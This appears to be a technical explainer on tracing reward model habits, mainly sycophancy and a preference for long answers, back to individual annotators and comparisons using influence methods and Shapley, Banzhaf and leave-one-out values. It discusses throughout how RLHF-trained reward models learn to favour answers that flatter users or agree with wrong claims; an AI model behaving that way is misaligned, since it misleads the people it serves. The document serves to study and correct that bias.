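# Attributing reward model behavior to individual annotators and preference comparisons

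## From human judgements to a reward model, and what attribution asks

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an answer written by a language model. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model learns from preference comparisons, in which a human annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. If annotators often pick the longer answer, or the one that agrees with the user, the score tends to rise with length or agreement, even if no one intended it to.

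Attribution means trying to trace such a habit back to the labels that produced it. These may be single comparisons, all of one annotator's labels, or a whole source, which is a set of comparisons the investigator treats as one unit, such as a dataset or a user-feedback channel. A developer who knows where a habit came from can correct the labels, rewrite the annotators' instructions or drop the source.

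### One comparison, from the screen to the score

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is surely visible from the Moon. Answer A praises the observation and agrees. Answer B explains that the wall is not visible from there. The annotator picks A.

What this click records depends on the interface. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an early design from the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they could not declare a tie. The developers then reduced the scale to a binary label for training, which discarded the strength of the preference. The label is also only relative, so one answer becomes the "chosen" answer even if both are wrong or both flatter the user.

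What remains is a prompt $x$, two answers and a label. The reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests, turns two scores into a probability that A wins:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters, since adding a constant to both changes nothing. The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

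$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Partway through training, the model might score the flattering answer A at 0.4 and the correct answer B at 1.2 (invented numbers). The gap is −0.8, so the model gives A a 0.31 probability of being chosen. The annotator picked A, so the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Had the annotator picked B, the probability would have been 0.69 and the loss 0.37. Training then shifts the gap towards the chosen answer, with a push equal to the probability the model gave the other answer, so a label that contradicts the model has a stronger effect than one that confirms it. Here the push towards flattery is 0.69.

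The formula has no term for the annotator. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive it from one possible set of assumptions: each answer has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases on the two answers behaves like a fresh random draw from a logistic distribution centred on zero. Bias of that kind averages out, but a lean towards flattery that annotators share would become part of the fitted score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats sycophancy as such a lean, a systematic preference for the stance the user has signalled. If the lean arises because people like being agreed with, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers.

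Each answer also has very few comparisons. In Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between anonymous language models, Sun and colleagues count 130 models in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. By contrast, an answer in reward-model training typically appears in just one comparison, so the network has to infer scores from features that many answers share. A label about the Great Wall can then raise the score of an answer about tax law that opens with the same sort of praise. Attribution is hard largely because the comparison responsible for a habit may look nothing like the answers where the habit shows up.

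### The counterfactual question

The aim of attribution is to determine how a specified behaviour would differ if certain labels had been absent, reversed or given less weight. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) considers the effect of altering or removing one training example, while *GUDA* (2026), a study of image-generating diffusion models, considers the effect of leaving out a group of examples. The direct method is to remove the labels, retrain by the same procedure and measure the difference, which *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats as the natural ground truth. Retraining for every comparison in a large dataset takes far too much computation, so most practical methods, including influence functions, estimate the result.

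The question is still incomplete until it specifies the unit, the behaviour and the intervention. Methods can disagree because they make different choices about these, not only because their estimates are poor. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing one choice at a time on a classifier of clothing images simple enough for them to compute the counterfactuals accurately. Ranking the training examples by their effect on the loss for a test image gave a significantly different order from ranking them by their effect on the model's raw output for the right class. The rankings also differed between removing an example and giving it extra weight. Li and colleagues count the retraining procedure as one of these choices too, because the ranking from a single training step was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking from re-optimising the model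 after a tiny change in an example's weight.

The choice of unit matters because labels interact. If ten annotators all reward flattery, removing one of them may change the reward model very little, since it is still trained on the other nine's labels. Adding up scores for single comparisons misses these effects, so an annotator's responsibility does not always equal the sum of their labels' responsibility.

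An experiment by Li and colleagues with a language model, Qwen3-8B, shows how the choice of behaviour affects attribution. They fine-tuned the model on science questions after corrupting the answers in some training examples and the explanations in others. Then they checked how well attribution scores picked out each kind, using a detection measure that reaches 1 when every corrupted example ranks above every clean one. When they measured behaviour at the answer itself, detection of the corrupted answers ran from 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the attribution method. When they measured it on the explanation text, with the same model and data, detection of those same examples fell to between 0.11 and 0.13. Qwen3-8B was not a reward model, but the lesson easily extends to reward models, where an investigator who measures general accuracy may never find the labels that led the model to favour flattery.

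The Great Wall comparison shows why the choice of intervention matters. Its label pushes the score gap towards A with a force of 0.69. Removing the label takes away 0.69, and halving its weight takes away about 0.35. Reversing it replaces that push with one of 0.31 in the opposite direction, a total change of 1.00. If the model already predicts a second comparison's label with probability 0.95, removing that label takes away only 0.05. Reversing it still changes the push by 1.00, because the sizes of the two opposing pushes always add up to one. So at this step of training, removing a label has a larger effect when the model gave that label a lower probability, while reversing it has the same effect for both comparisons.

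### Turning a habit into a number

Measuring a behaviour requires a target set, which is a set of examples chosen to reveal that behaviour. The trained model's score on this set is called its utility. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) built one set of 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer is helpful and short, and another of 171 in which it is helpful and objective, without flattery. A reward model that favours long answers has a high loss on the first set, and a sycophantic one has a high loss on the second.

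Measuring a quirk, such as a preference for lists or jargon, requires pairs of answers that differ in little else. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature at a time, with 100 queries per feature, and computed two rates. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the model under test favours the altered answer. The miscalibration rate is the share in which its choice differs from the majority of three human judges, which helps show whether people share the model's preference. The reward models favoured list-formatted answers in 89.5% of pairs but disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, because people liked the lists too. For jargon and vagueness, the disagreement exceeded 50%. With a target set of only 100 pairs, a rate near one half has a standard error of about five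 percentage points, so a small difference between two annotators could disappear on a new set of pairs.

For sycophancy, the target set also has to include cases where the agreeing answer is wrong. When the user is right, the agreeing answer is also the correct one, so a high score for it doesn't show whether the model is rewarding agreement or correctness. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) measures a reward model's accuracy when the wrong answer is the flattering one. The utility can then be the error rate on such pairs, or the share in which the flattering answer gets the higher score.

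An annotator's value is defined here as the utility of the model trained with their labels minus the utility of the model trained without them. If the utility measures an unwanted behaviour, a positive value means that the annotator is partly responsible for it. For example, if the model trained on the full data scores the flattering answer higher in 60 of 100 pairs, and leaving out one annotator lowers this to 52, that annotator's value is +8 percentage points. If the utility were accuracy instead, a harmful annotator would get a negative value. Published sign conventions differ, so results are easy to misread. Li and colleagues subtract in the other order, so removing a label that supports the behaviour gives a negative value. In Min and colleagues' work, a positive score means that a label is harmful because it raises the loss on the target set.

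A blind spot is a kind of prompt or a quality of answers that the reward model cannot judge. It can be measured by the model's accuracy on a target set from that area, where 50% is chance. Existing labels may have caused it by teaching the model to rely on the wrong feature, or the relevant comparisons may be missing. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a penalty for wrong probabilities on the pairs that annotators compared. The loss does not directly constrain the model on other pairs, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the data leave the reward underdetermined there.

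Pukdee and colleagues also define a measure of coverage called connectivity. It is low when two scoring functions can nearly agree on all the training comparisons and still disagree widely on the test answers. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested each model on general instruction-following prompts from UltraFeedback, one of the four.

| Training data | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Average score margin | Accuracy |
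|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues attribute the weak results of the first two datasets to their emphasis on safety, which leaves ordinary requests thinly covered. But coverage and results are only loosely linked here. PKU-SafeRLHF has the worst coverage yet slightly outperforms HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test used similar prompts, and the test labels came from another reward model. Gaps of some kind in preference data do seem common. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) found no reward model that ranked high on every dimension of quality it tested, and suggests that one reason may be that the preference data neglects some dimensions.

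Assigning credit to existing labels cannot reveal a gap of this kind. If a reward model scores 50% on questions about Welsh tenancy law because no annotator ever saw one, removing any comparison, annotator or source leaves the score at 50%. Each therefore gets a value of zero, as it would if the data were harmless. To find the gap, the investigator has to examine what the comparisons cover.

### Which datasets identify their annotators

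An annotator can serve as the unit of attribution only if the records link the labels that one person gave, and public datasets differ in whether they do this. PRISM links the ratings of 1,500 people, who scored answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. *Drift* (2025) reproduces a sample PRISM record with a user code next to the person's age, education and religion, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) used the link to find people who had rated the same content twice. In Community Alignment, annotators choose the best of four answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced this dataset and counts 3,603 annotators in five countries, with a median of 67 comparisons each. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that the dataset has extensive metadata on its users. In both PRISM and Community Alignment, the person who wrote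 the prompt also labelled the answers, an arrangement that should make sycophancy worst. OpenAI's older *summarize from feedback* dataset attaches a worker code, a batch number and a confidence rating to its judgements of summaries.

*PEARL* (2026), a paper on personalised learning from preferences, lists user IDs for OpenAssistant, a crowd-sourced set of more than 10,000 conversation trees. Volunteers both wrote and ranked the messages, so an auditor should check that a user ID identifies the person who ranked a message, not the person who wrote it.

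A table in the same paper reports no user IDs in Chatbot Arena or in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which has over 160,000 pairs according to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). The table is not fully reliable, since it describes UltraFeedback's raters as crowdworkers when a language model produced those ratings, so anyone planning an audit should check the actual release. UltraFeedback therefore has no human annotator to identify, and neither does SHP, which infers preferences from the collective votes of Reddit users, according to its dataset card on DagsHub.

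HH-RLHF has no annotator codes, so Min and colleagues, who work with it, can attribute behavior to a comparison or to the dataset but not to a person. Where codes do exist, each person contributes little data. PRISM has at most 50 instances per user, which is too few, according to *Drift*, to build a reliable reward model for one person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. For now, then, it is mostly only the developer of a deployed model who can trace its behavior to particular annotators.

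## Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values for three annotators

Even when records link each label to a person, an investigator has to choose a rule for dividing responsibility among the annotators. An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Annotators A, B and C supply all the comparisons for a reward model. A and B both prefer flattering answers, and they label so similarly that adding one's labels to the other's doesn't change the model's behavior. C is careful and usually prefers the correct answer to the flattering one.

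The utility here is the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model scores the flattering answer higher, minus the 50% expected by chance. A coalition is any subset of the annotators, including the empty one, so three annotators form eight coalitions. The developer trains a reward model on each.

| Labels used | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
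| Utility (points) | 0 | 20 | 20 | −4 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The model trained on everyone's labels has a utility of 12, so it favours the flattering answer in 62% of pairs.

### Removing one annotator at a time

An annotator's leave-one-out value is the utility with all the labels minus the utility without that annotator's labels. Without A, the utility is still 12, so A's value is 12 − 12 = 0. B's value is 0 for the same reason. Without C, the utility rises to 20, so C's value is 12 − 20 = −8. These values correctly show that C reduces the flattery, but they don't attribute the flattery to any annotator, because when either A or B is removed, the other's labels still produce the same amount.

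Dropping both A and B would lower the utility by 16 points, from 12 to −4, so the zeros don't show that their labels are harmless. The same was true of the ten like-minded annotators described earlier.

### Averaging over coalitions

Shapley and Banzhaf values also account for the smaller coalitions, where A and B don't always make each other redundant. Both use marginal contributions, which are the changes in utility when an annotator joins a coalition. Annotator A adds 20 points to the empty coalition, nothing to B, 16 to C (from −4 to 12), and nothing to B and C together. Annotator C contributes −4 to the empty coalition and −8 to each of the others.

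The Banzhaf value is the plain average over all the coalitions an annotator could join:

$$\text{A: } \frac{20+0+16+0}{4}=9 \qquad \text{C: } \frac{-4-8-8-8}{4}=-7$$

The Shapley value first averages the contributions to coalitions of the same size, then averages across the sizes:

$$\text{A: } \frac{1}{3}\left(20+\frac{0+16}{2}+0\right)=9.33 \qquad \text{C: } \frac{-4-8-8}{3}=-6.67$$

The Shapley value is also the average amount an annotator adds when the three join one at a time, taken over all six possible orders. A joins first in two orders and adds 20 each time, joins second, after C, in one and adds 16, and adds nothing in the other three. A's average is 56/6, or 9.33 again.

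| Method | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Shapley | 9.33 | 9.33 | −6.67 | 12 |
| Banzhaf | 9 | 9 | −7 | 11 |

Shapley and Banzhaf values are averages and don't predict the effect of a particular removal. Annotator A's Shapley value is 9.33, but removing A alone doesn't lower the flattery. Removing both A and B lowers it by 16, while their Shapley values add up to 18.67 and their Banzhaf values to 18. Anyone planning to drop a group of annotators should retrain without that group and measure the result.

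### The formula and the axioms

All three methods are semivalues, which are weighted averages of marginal contributions in which a coalition's weight depends only on its size. For a set $N$ of $n$ members and a utility $U$, member $i$ has the value

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} w_{|S|}\,\bigl[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\bigr], \qquad \sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{s}w_s=1$$

Here $S$ runs over every coalition without $i$, and $w_s$ is the weight of each coalition with $s$ members. The second equation makes the weights of all these coalitions add up to one.

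Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, list the four axioms that together single out the Shapley value:

- Dummy: a member who changes the utility by the same amount in every coalition has that amount as their value. An annotator whose labels never matter therefore gets zero.
- Symmetry: two members who would make the same difference to every coalition of the others have equal values, as A and B do.
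- Linearity: if the utility is a weighted sum of two measures, such as flattery on medical questions and flattery on coding questions, each member's value is the same weighted sum of their values on the two measures.
- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference in utility between the full coalition and the empty one, here 12.

Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1981), in *Value theory without efficiency*, dropped the fourth axiom and worked out which rules remain, called the semivalues. The definition of a semivalue also includes a positivity condition, which excludes negative weights.

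The last column below shows the weight each method puts on coalitions of zero, one and two other annotators when there are three in all.

| Method | Weight of one coalition of $s$ others | Total weight on 0, 1 and 2 others |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 if $s=n-1$, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Shapley | $1/\left(n\binom{n-1}{s}\right)$ | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Banzhaf | $1/2^{n-1}$ | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |

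Beta Shapley is a whole family of semivalues, introduced by Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*. Two positive numbers, α and β, control its weights:

$$w_s=\frac{\prod_{k=1}^{s}(\beta+k-1)\,\prod_{k=1}^{n-1-s}(\alpha+k-1)}{\prod_{k=1}^{n-1}(\alpha+\beta+k-1)}$$

With α = β = 1 this is the ordinary Shapley value. Raising α moves weight towards small coalitions, while raising β moves it towards large ones and brings the result closer to leave-one-out. Kwon and Zou prefer small coalitions because a single member's effect on a large coalition is tiny and easily lost in noise. For the three annotators, Beta(4,1) puts weights of 2/3, 4/15 and 1/15 on coalitions of zero, one and two others, which gives A and B 15.47 each and C −5.33. Beta(1,4) reverses the weights and gives A and B 3.47 each and C −7.73.

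Once the eight utilities are known, switching between these methods requires no further training. The method for reconstructing coalitions in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) also works with any semivalue weights. The main computational difficulty is the number of coalitions, which doubles with each new annotator. With thirty annotators, there are more than a billion, so in practice developers have to estimate the values from a sample.

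### How much data each method leaves in

The differences between the methods are easier to see through a formula that Kwon and Zou use to build semivalues. Suppose each of the other annotators independently enters the training data with probability $t$, and A then joins. A finds nobody there with probability $(1-t)^2$ and adds 20. With probability $t(1-t)$ A finds only C and adds 16. If B is present, A adds nothing. So A's expected contribution is

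$$20(1-t)^2+16\,t(1-t)=20-24t+4t^2$$

The same reasoning for C gives $-4-8t+4t^2$.

| Probability of including each other annotator | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's expected contribution | 20 | 14.25 | 9 | 4.25 | 0 |
| C's expected contribution | −4 | −5.75 | −7 | −7.75 | −8 |

The right-hand column, where everyone else is present, gives the leave-one-out values, and the middle column gives the Banzhaf values. Shapley averages over all inclusion probabilities from 0 to 1, equally weighted. Beta(4,1) draws the probability from a distribution with a mean of 0.2, so most of its weight falls where A and B are rarely included together. When a method keeps more of the other labels, B's labels are more often present to make up for the absence of A's.

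With many members, Banzhaf puts most of its weight on models trained on about half the data. If the members are 10,000 single comparisons, about 95% of the weight falls on training sets containing between 49% and 51% of them. Shapley spreads its weight evenly across training set sizes, so about a tenth of it falls on sets smaller than a tenth of the data. A reward model trained on so few comparisons may have learned very little. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point out that a training procedure designed for the full data may not be well defined on tiny subsets. The software package opendataval ignores coalitions of fewer than five members by default.

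To stay close to the deployed model without going all the way to leave-one-out, an investigator can use a weighted Banzhaf value, which sets the inclusion probability to a number other than one half. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) describes this family alongside Beta Shapley. At a probability of 0.9, A's value is only 1.64, because B's labels are nearly always included already. The choice of probability depends on whether the investigator wants to measure what an annotator's labels contribute when few others are present, which calls for a low value, or what they add to a nearly complete dataset, which calls for a high one.

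### Paying annotators and ranking them

Efficiency matters when someone has to divide a fixed total. Suppose the same numbers measured an improvement the developer wanted, and the developer had $12,000 to share out at $1,000 per point. Shapley values would distribute exactly $12,000, with C's negative value counted as a debt. Banzhaf values would leave $1,000 undistributed. Beta(4,1) values add up to 25.6, so they would require $25,600. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) calls a payment rule "budget-balanced" if it always distributes exactly the total. Shapley is the only semivalue with this property for every utility.

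The sum of the values hardly matters when deciding whose labels to reread first. Doubling every value changes the total but not the order, which is one reason Kwon and Zou consider efficiency inessential in machine learning. Wang and Jia add that the utility often has no direct relation to money. Diehl and Wilson distinguish decisions based on the size of the values from decisions based on rank or on filtering out the lowest-valued data, and only the first kind requires a meaningful total.

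Efficiency makes the annotators' shares add up to 100%, but they still aren't sensible percentages. A and B each have a value of 9.33, which is 78% of the 12-point total, and C's share is −56%. It would be strange to write in an audit that A is responsible for 78% of the flattery when B's share is also 78%.

Leave-one-out also ranks A and B above C, since 0 is greater than −8. But if a fourth annotator, D, supplies labels that never affect the utility, D's leave-one-out value is also 0, so the ranking can't separate D, who is harmless, from A and B, who taught the model to flatter. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are still zero for D and well above zero for A and B.

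### When Shapley and Banzhaf disagree about the order

With three members, Shapley and Banzhaf never disagree about the order. Wang and Jia give a formula for the gap between two members' values. In the notation used here, it is

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\bigl(w_{|S|}+w_{|S|+1}\bigr)\bigl[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S\cup\{j\})\bigr]$$

For each coalition of the remaining members, the formula takes the utility with $i$ added, subtracts the utility with $j$ added instead, and weights the difference.

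When two of the three annotators are compared, the third is either present or absent. Shapley weights each case by 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, and Banzhaf weights each by 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The two methods therefore give the same gap between any two annotators' values, whatever the utilities are. The gap between A and C is 16 points.

With four annotators, the weights differ. Suppose the annotators are $i$, $j$, $k$ and $l$. Alone, $i$'s data produces 5 points more flattery than $j$'s. Combined with data from only $k$ or only $l$, it produces 3 points less than $j$'s would, and combined with data from both, it produces the same amount.

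| Others present | $i$'s lead over $j$ | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | +5 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| $k$ | −3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| $l$ | −3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| $k$ and $l$ | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The Shapley gap is 5/3 − 3/6 − 3/6 = +0.67, so $i$ appears more responsible, but the Banzhaf gap is 5/4 − 3/4 − 3/4 = −0.25, which makes $j$ appear more responsible. Leave-one-out gives them equal values because it uses only the last row. Shapley and Banzhaf disagree on the same training runs and labels because Shapley puts more weight on the case where neither $k$ nor $l$ is present.

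Saari and Sieberg's *Some Surprising Properties of Power Indices* studies the same problem in measures of voting power. It shows that the Shapley and Banzhaf rankings agree for three players but can be exactly opposite with more players. It also gives a 15-player game in which the wider range of such measures produces over a trillion different strict rankings.

That result shows what is possible but not how often it happens with annotators. In the gap formula, if $i$ leads $j$ in every coalition of the others, every term is positive or zero, so no semivalue can put $j$ ahead. A reversal therefore requires $i$ to lead $j$ in some coalitions and trail in others. If the two methods rank a pair of annotators differently, an investigator can look for the coalitions where the lead switches.

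### One annotator with two accounts

Now suppose A and B are two accounts held by one person. Merging them leaves two members, the person and C. The person adds 20 points to the empty coalition and 16 to C. With two members, Shapley and Banzhaf values are both the average of these contributions, so the person's value is 18. If the accounts are left separate, A's and B's values sum to 18.67 under Shapley and 18 under Banzhaf.

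The property behind the unchanged 18 is 2-efficiency. Casajus and Takeng (2024), in *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value*, define it through a merged game, in which two members are always present or absent together. A method is 2-efficient if the two members' separate values always add up to the value of the merged member:

$$\phi_i(U)+\phi_j(U)=\phi_{ij}(U_{ij})$$

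*Amalgamating players, symmetry and the Banzhaf value* (Casajus, 2010) proves that only the Banzhaf value satisfies both this property and the dummy axiom. The Shapley value instead guarantees that the total stays the same when all the members merge into one.

2-efficiency preserves only the combined value of the pair that merges. In the example, C's Banzhaf value moves from −7 to −6 when A and B become one member, although C's labels haven't changed. For the same reason, the property doesn't extend to three accounts. If one person has three interchangeable accounts, each has a Banzhaf value of 4.5, or 13.5 in total. Merging two of them gives a member with a value of 9, as 2-efficiency requires, but the third account's value also rises from 4.5 to 9, which brings the total to 18.

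Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, derived formulas for any number of such copies. They assume that a second copy adds nothing once one is present, and that a member's contribution never grows as the coalition grows. The example meets both conditions, so the formulas give the person's total value:

| Number of accounts | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
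|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 0 | 18.67 | 18 |
| 3 | 0 | 19 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 19.64 | 0.35 |

The Banzhaf column is attractive for setting payments because annotators never earn more by opening extra accounts. It is worrying for tracing a bad habit, because the values would be the same if the ten accounts belonged to ten different people who all rewarded flattery in the same way. Those ten people would get a combined Banzhaf value of 0.35, even though dropping all of them would remove 16 points of flattery. A random half of the annotators almost always includes at least one of the ten, so adding another changes nothing. The Banzhaf value then has nearly the same weakness as leave-one-out. Real annotators are never exact copies, which should soften the effect, but it could still matter when many people share a lean towards flattery. Shapley assigns most of the responsibility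 to the group because it gives more weight to small coalitions that don't yet include any of the ten.

Rescaling the Banzhaf values so that they add up to the full utility doesn't solve this. Burnat and Davidson warn that rescaling can turn a loss from splitting into a gain. In the example with two accounts, the Banzhaf values sum to 11, and scaling them up to 12 raises the pair's total from 18 to 19.64, a bigger gain than under Shapley. With ten accounts, the values sum to −7.64 because C's negative value outweighs the rest. Scaling that sum to +12 multiplies every value by a negative number, so the flattering annotators appear to reduce flattery.

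Splitting can also increase a provider's total Shapley value when each account's data is worthless without the others'. Burnat and Davidson describe two data providers whose data is worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one provider splits its data between two accounts, and the data is worth something only when all three accounts are present, each account gets 1/3 and the splitter's share rises to 2/3. From this they prove that no payment rule can both give every reported account its exact Shapley value and ensure that nobody gains by splitting.

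They measured the effect on a simple classifier with eight data providers, one of which split its data across three accounts. Averaged over 50 runs, splitting multiplied that provider's total Shapley value by 1.60 and its total Banzhaf value by 0.93. They propose grouping the accounts first and calculating values for the groups. Splitting gained the provider nothing when accounts were grouped by their true owners. Grouping by similarity between examples still left its Shapley value at 1.61 times the original, because the three accounts held different examples and nothing in the data linked them. A developer who suspects that one annotator has several accounts would need other evidence, such as payment details or working patterns, before merging the accounts' labels.

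## How Shapley and Banzhaf values cope with random training and wrong labels

In the example with three annotators, every coalition had one exact utility. In real training, the utility varies with the random seed, a number the developer can set that determines the neural network's starting weights and the order of its training data. This variation is called utility noise. For example, if the developer retrains on the labels of A and C with a new seed, the utility of 12 points might come out as 10 or 15.

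Label noise means wrong labels in the training data, for example because an annotator misread a prompt or clicked the wrong answer. Every training run on the same data uses the same wrong labels, so averaging over many seeds reduces utility noise but not label noise. Unlike utility noise, which is only a nuisance, wrong labels are often what the investigator wants to find.

Wang and Jia studied both problems in their Data Banzhaf paper, using images and tables of numbers rather than preferences. They prove that no semivalue is more robust than the Banzhaf value to utility noise, such as the noise from random training. The proof doesn't cover wrong labels, and the only evidence on those comes from experiments with mixed results.

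### Five seeds, five rankings

Wang and Jia took 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and gave a tenth of them wrong labels. For the Shapley and Banzhaf values, they sampled 50,000 coalitions of images each and trained a small classifier on every coalition with five different seeds. For leave-one-out, they retrained on the 2,001 coalitions it needs repeatedly, up to the same total number of training runs. The utility was accuracy on separate test images.

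This gave five sets of values per method. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Between the five sets' rankings of 20 of the images, 5 of them mislabelled, it averaged about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. With leave-one-out and Shapley, a new seed produced an almost entirely new ranking. Fewer than 10% of the images that these two methods placed at the top or bottom stayed there in all five sets.

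The five sets of Banzhaf values behind the 0.856 correlation all used the same coalitions. If an image happened to land in unusually good coalitions, its value was too high in all five sets, and the rankings agreed on that error too. The correlation therefore measures repeatability across seeds, and would probably be lower if each set used a fresh sample of coalitions. The comparison also mixes differences between the values with differences between the procedures for estimating them, some of which get much more information from each training run than others.

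### The safety margin

Wang and Jia's theorem avoids the second problem by assuming that the values are computed exactly, with a model trained on each coalition. It applies to pairs of members $i$ and $j$ that are "τ-distinguishable", meaning that at every coalition size, adding $i$ to a coalition of other members produces a true utility at least τ higher, on average, than adding $j$.

Noise then changes the utilities of the $2^n$ coalitions. The size of the whole disturbance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, like the length of a vector. The safety margin is the size of the smallest disturbance that can reverse the order of some τ-distinguishable pair. With the weights $w_s$ from the general formula for semivalues, it is

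$$\text{Safe}=\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\sum_{s=0}^{n-2}\binom{n-2}{s}\,(w_s+w_{s+1})^2}}$$

The terms $w_s+w_{s+1}$ multiply the lead of $i$ over $j$ in the formula for the gap between their values. If a method puts nearly all its weight on a few coalitions, the sum of the squared terms is large, and a small disturbance to the utilities of those coalitions is enough to reverse the order of $i$ and $j$. Equal weights minimize this sum, so Banzhaf has the largest margin.

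| Method | Safety margin | 3 members | 10 members | 20 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $\tau$ | τ | τ | τ |
| Shapley | $\tau(n-1)\big/\sqrt{\sum_{s=0}^{n-2}\binom{n-2}{s}^{-1}}$ | 1.41τ | 5.84τ | 13.0τ |
| Banzhaf | $\tau\,2^{n/2-1}$ | 1.41τ | 16τ | 512τ |

For ten members, the sum under the square root in the formula for Shapley's margin is 2.371, so the margin is 9τ/√2.371, or 5.84τ. Shapley and Banzhaf have the same margin with three members, because in that case they always give the same gap between two members.

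These published formulas are all slightly too large. Under leave-one-out, $i$ leads $j$ by τ when the utility without $j$ is τ higher than the utility without $i$. Lowering the utility without $j$ by τ/2 and raising the utility without $i$ by τ/2 closes the gap, and that disturbance has size τ/√2, not τ. Every row is too large by the same factor of √2, so the comparison between methods still holds.

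Banzhaf's margin of 512τ looks enormous, but the noise grows too. If each utility has an independent error of typical size σ, the $2^n$ squared errors add up to about $2^n\sigma^2$, so the disturbance has size $2^{n/2}\sigma$. Dividing the Banzhaf margin by this gives

$$\frac{\tau\,2^{n/2-1}}{2^{n/2}\sigma}=\frac{\tau}{2\sigma}$$

for any number of members. For ten members, the noise has size 32σ, and Shapley's margin is only 0.18τ/σ times as large. For twenty, the noise has size 1,024σ and Shapley's ratio falls to 0.013τ/σ. Leave-one-out does worse still, with 0.03τ/σ and 0.001τ/σ.

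This comparison assumes the worst case, where all the noise acts in the most damaging direction. Independent errors mostly cancel out. With ten members and exact values, the noise in the gap between two members has a standard deviation of 1.41σ for leave-one-out, 0.24σ for Shapley and 0.09σ for Banzhaf. If σ is 2 percentage points, these are 2.8, 0.5 and 0.2 points. Shapley values would therefore be quite usable here if the developer could train all 1,024 models, and the choice between Shapley and Banzhaf would matter only when two members' values are close.

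The theorem also doesn't cover the redundant annotators who caused problems earlier. When B and C are both present, adding A changes the utility no more than adding the harmless annotator D does. A and D are therefore not τ-distinguishable for any positive τ, so the theorem guarantees nothing about their order.

### Noise that depends on the coalition

The safety margin treats a change to any coalition's utility alike. Li and Yu (2023), in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, asked what happens if some coalitions are noisier than others. In their model, a coalition's error is a product of $n$ random factors, one for each member, and a member's factor depends on whether that member is in the coalition. Let $v_{\text{in}}$ be the variance of the factor for a member who is present, $v_{\text{out}}$ the variance for one who is absent, and $c$ their covariance, which has to be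 smaller than both. The most robust semivalue is then a weighted Banzhaf value, which includes each other member with probability

$$t^*=\frac{v_{\text{out}}-c}{v_{\text{out}}+v_{\text{in}}-2c}$$

Here, "most robust" means that the values have the lowest entropy, a measure of their overall uncertainty, under the worst noise that fits the model. The term has a different meaning in Wang and Jia's theorem.

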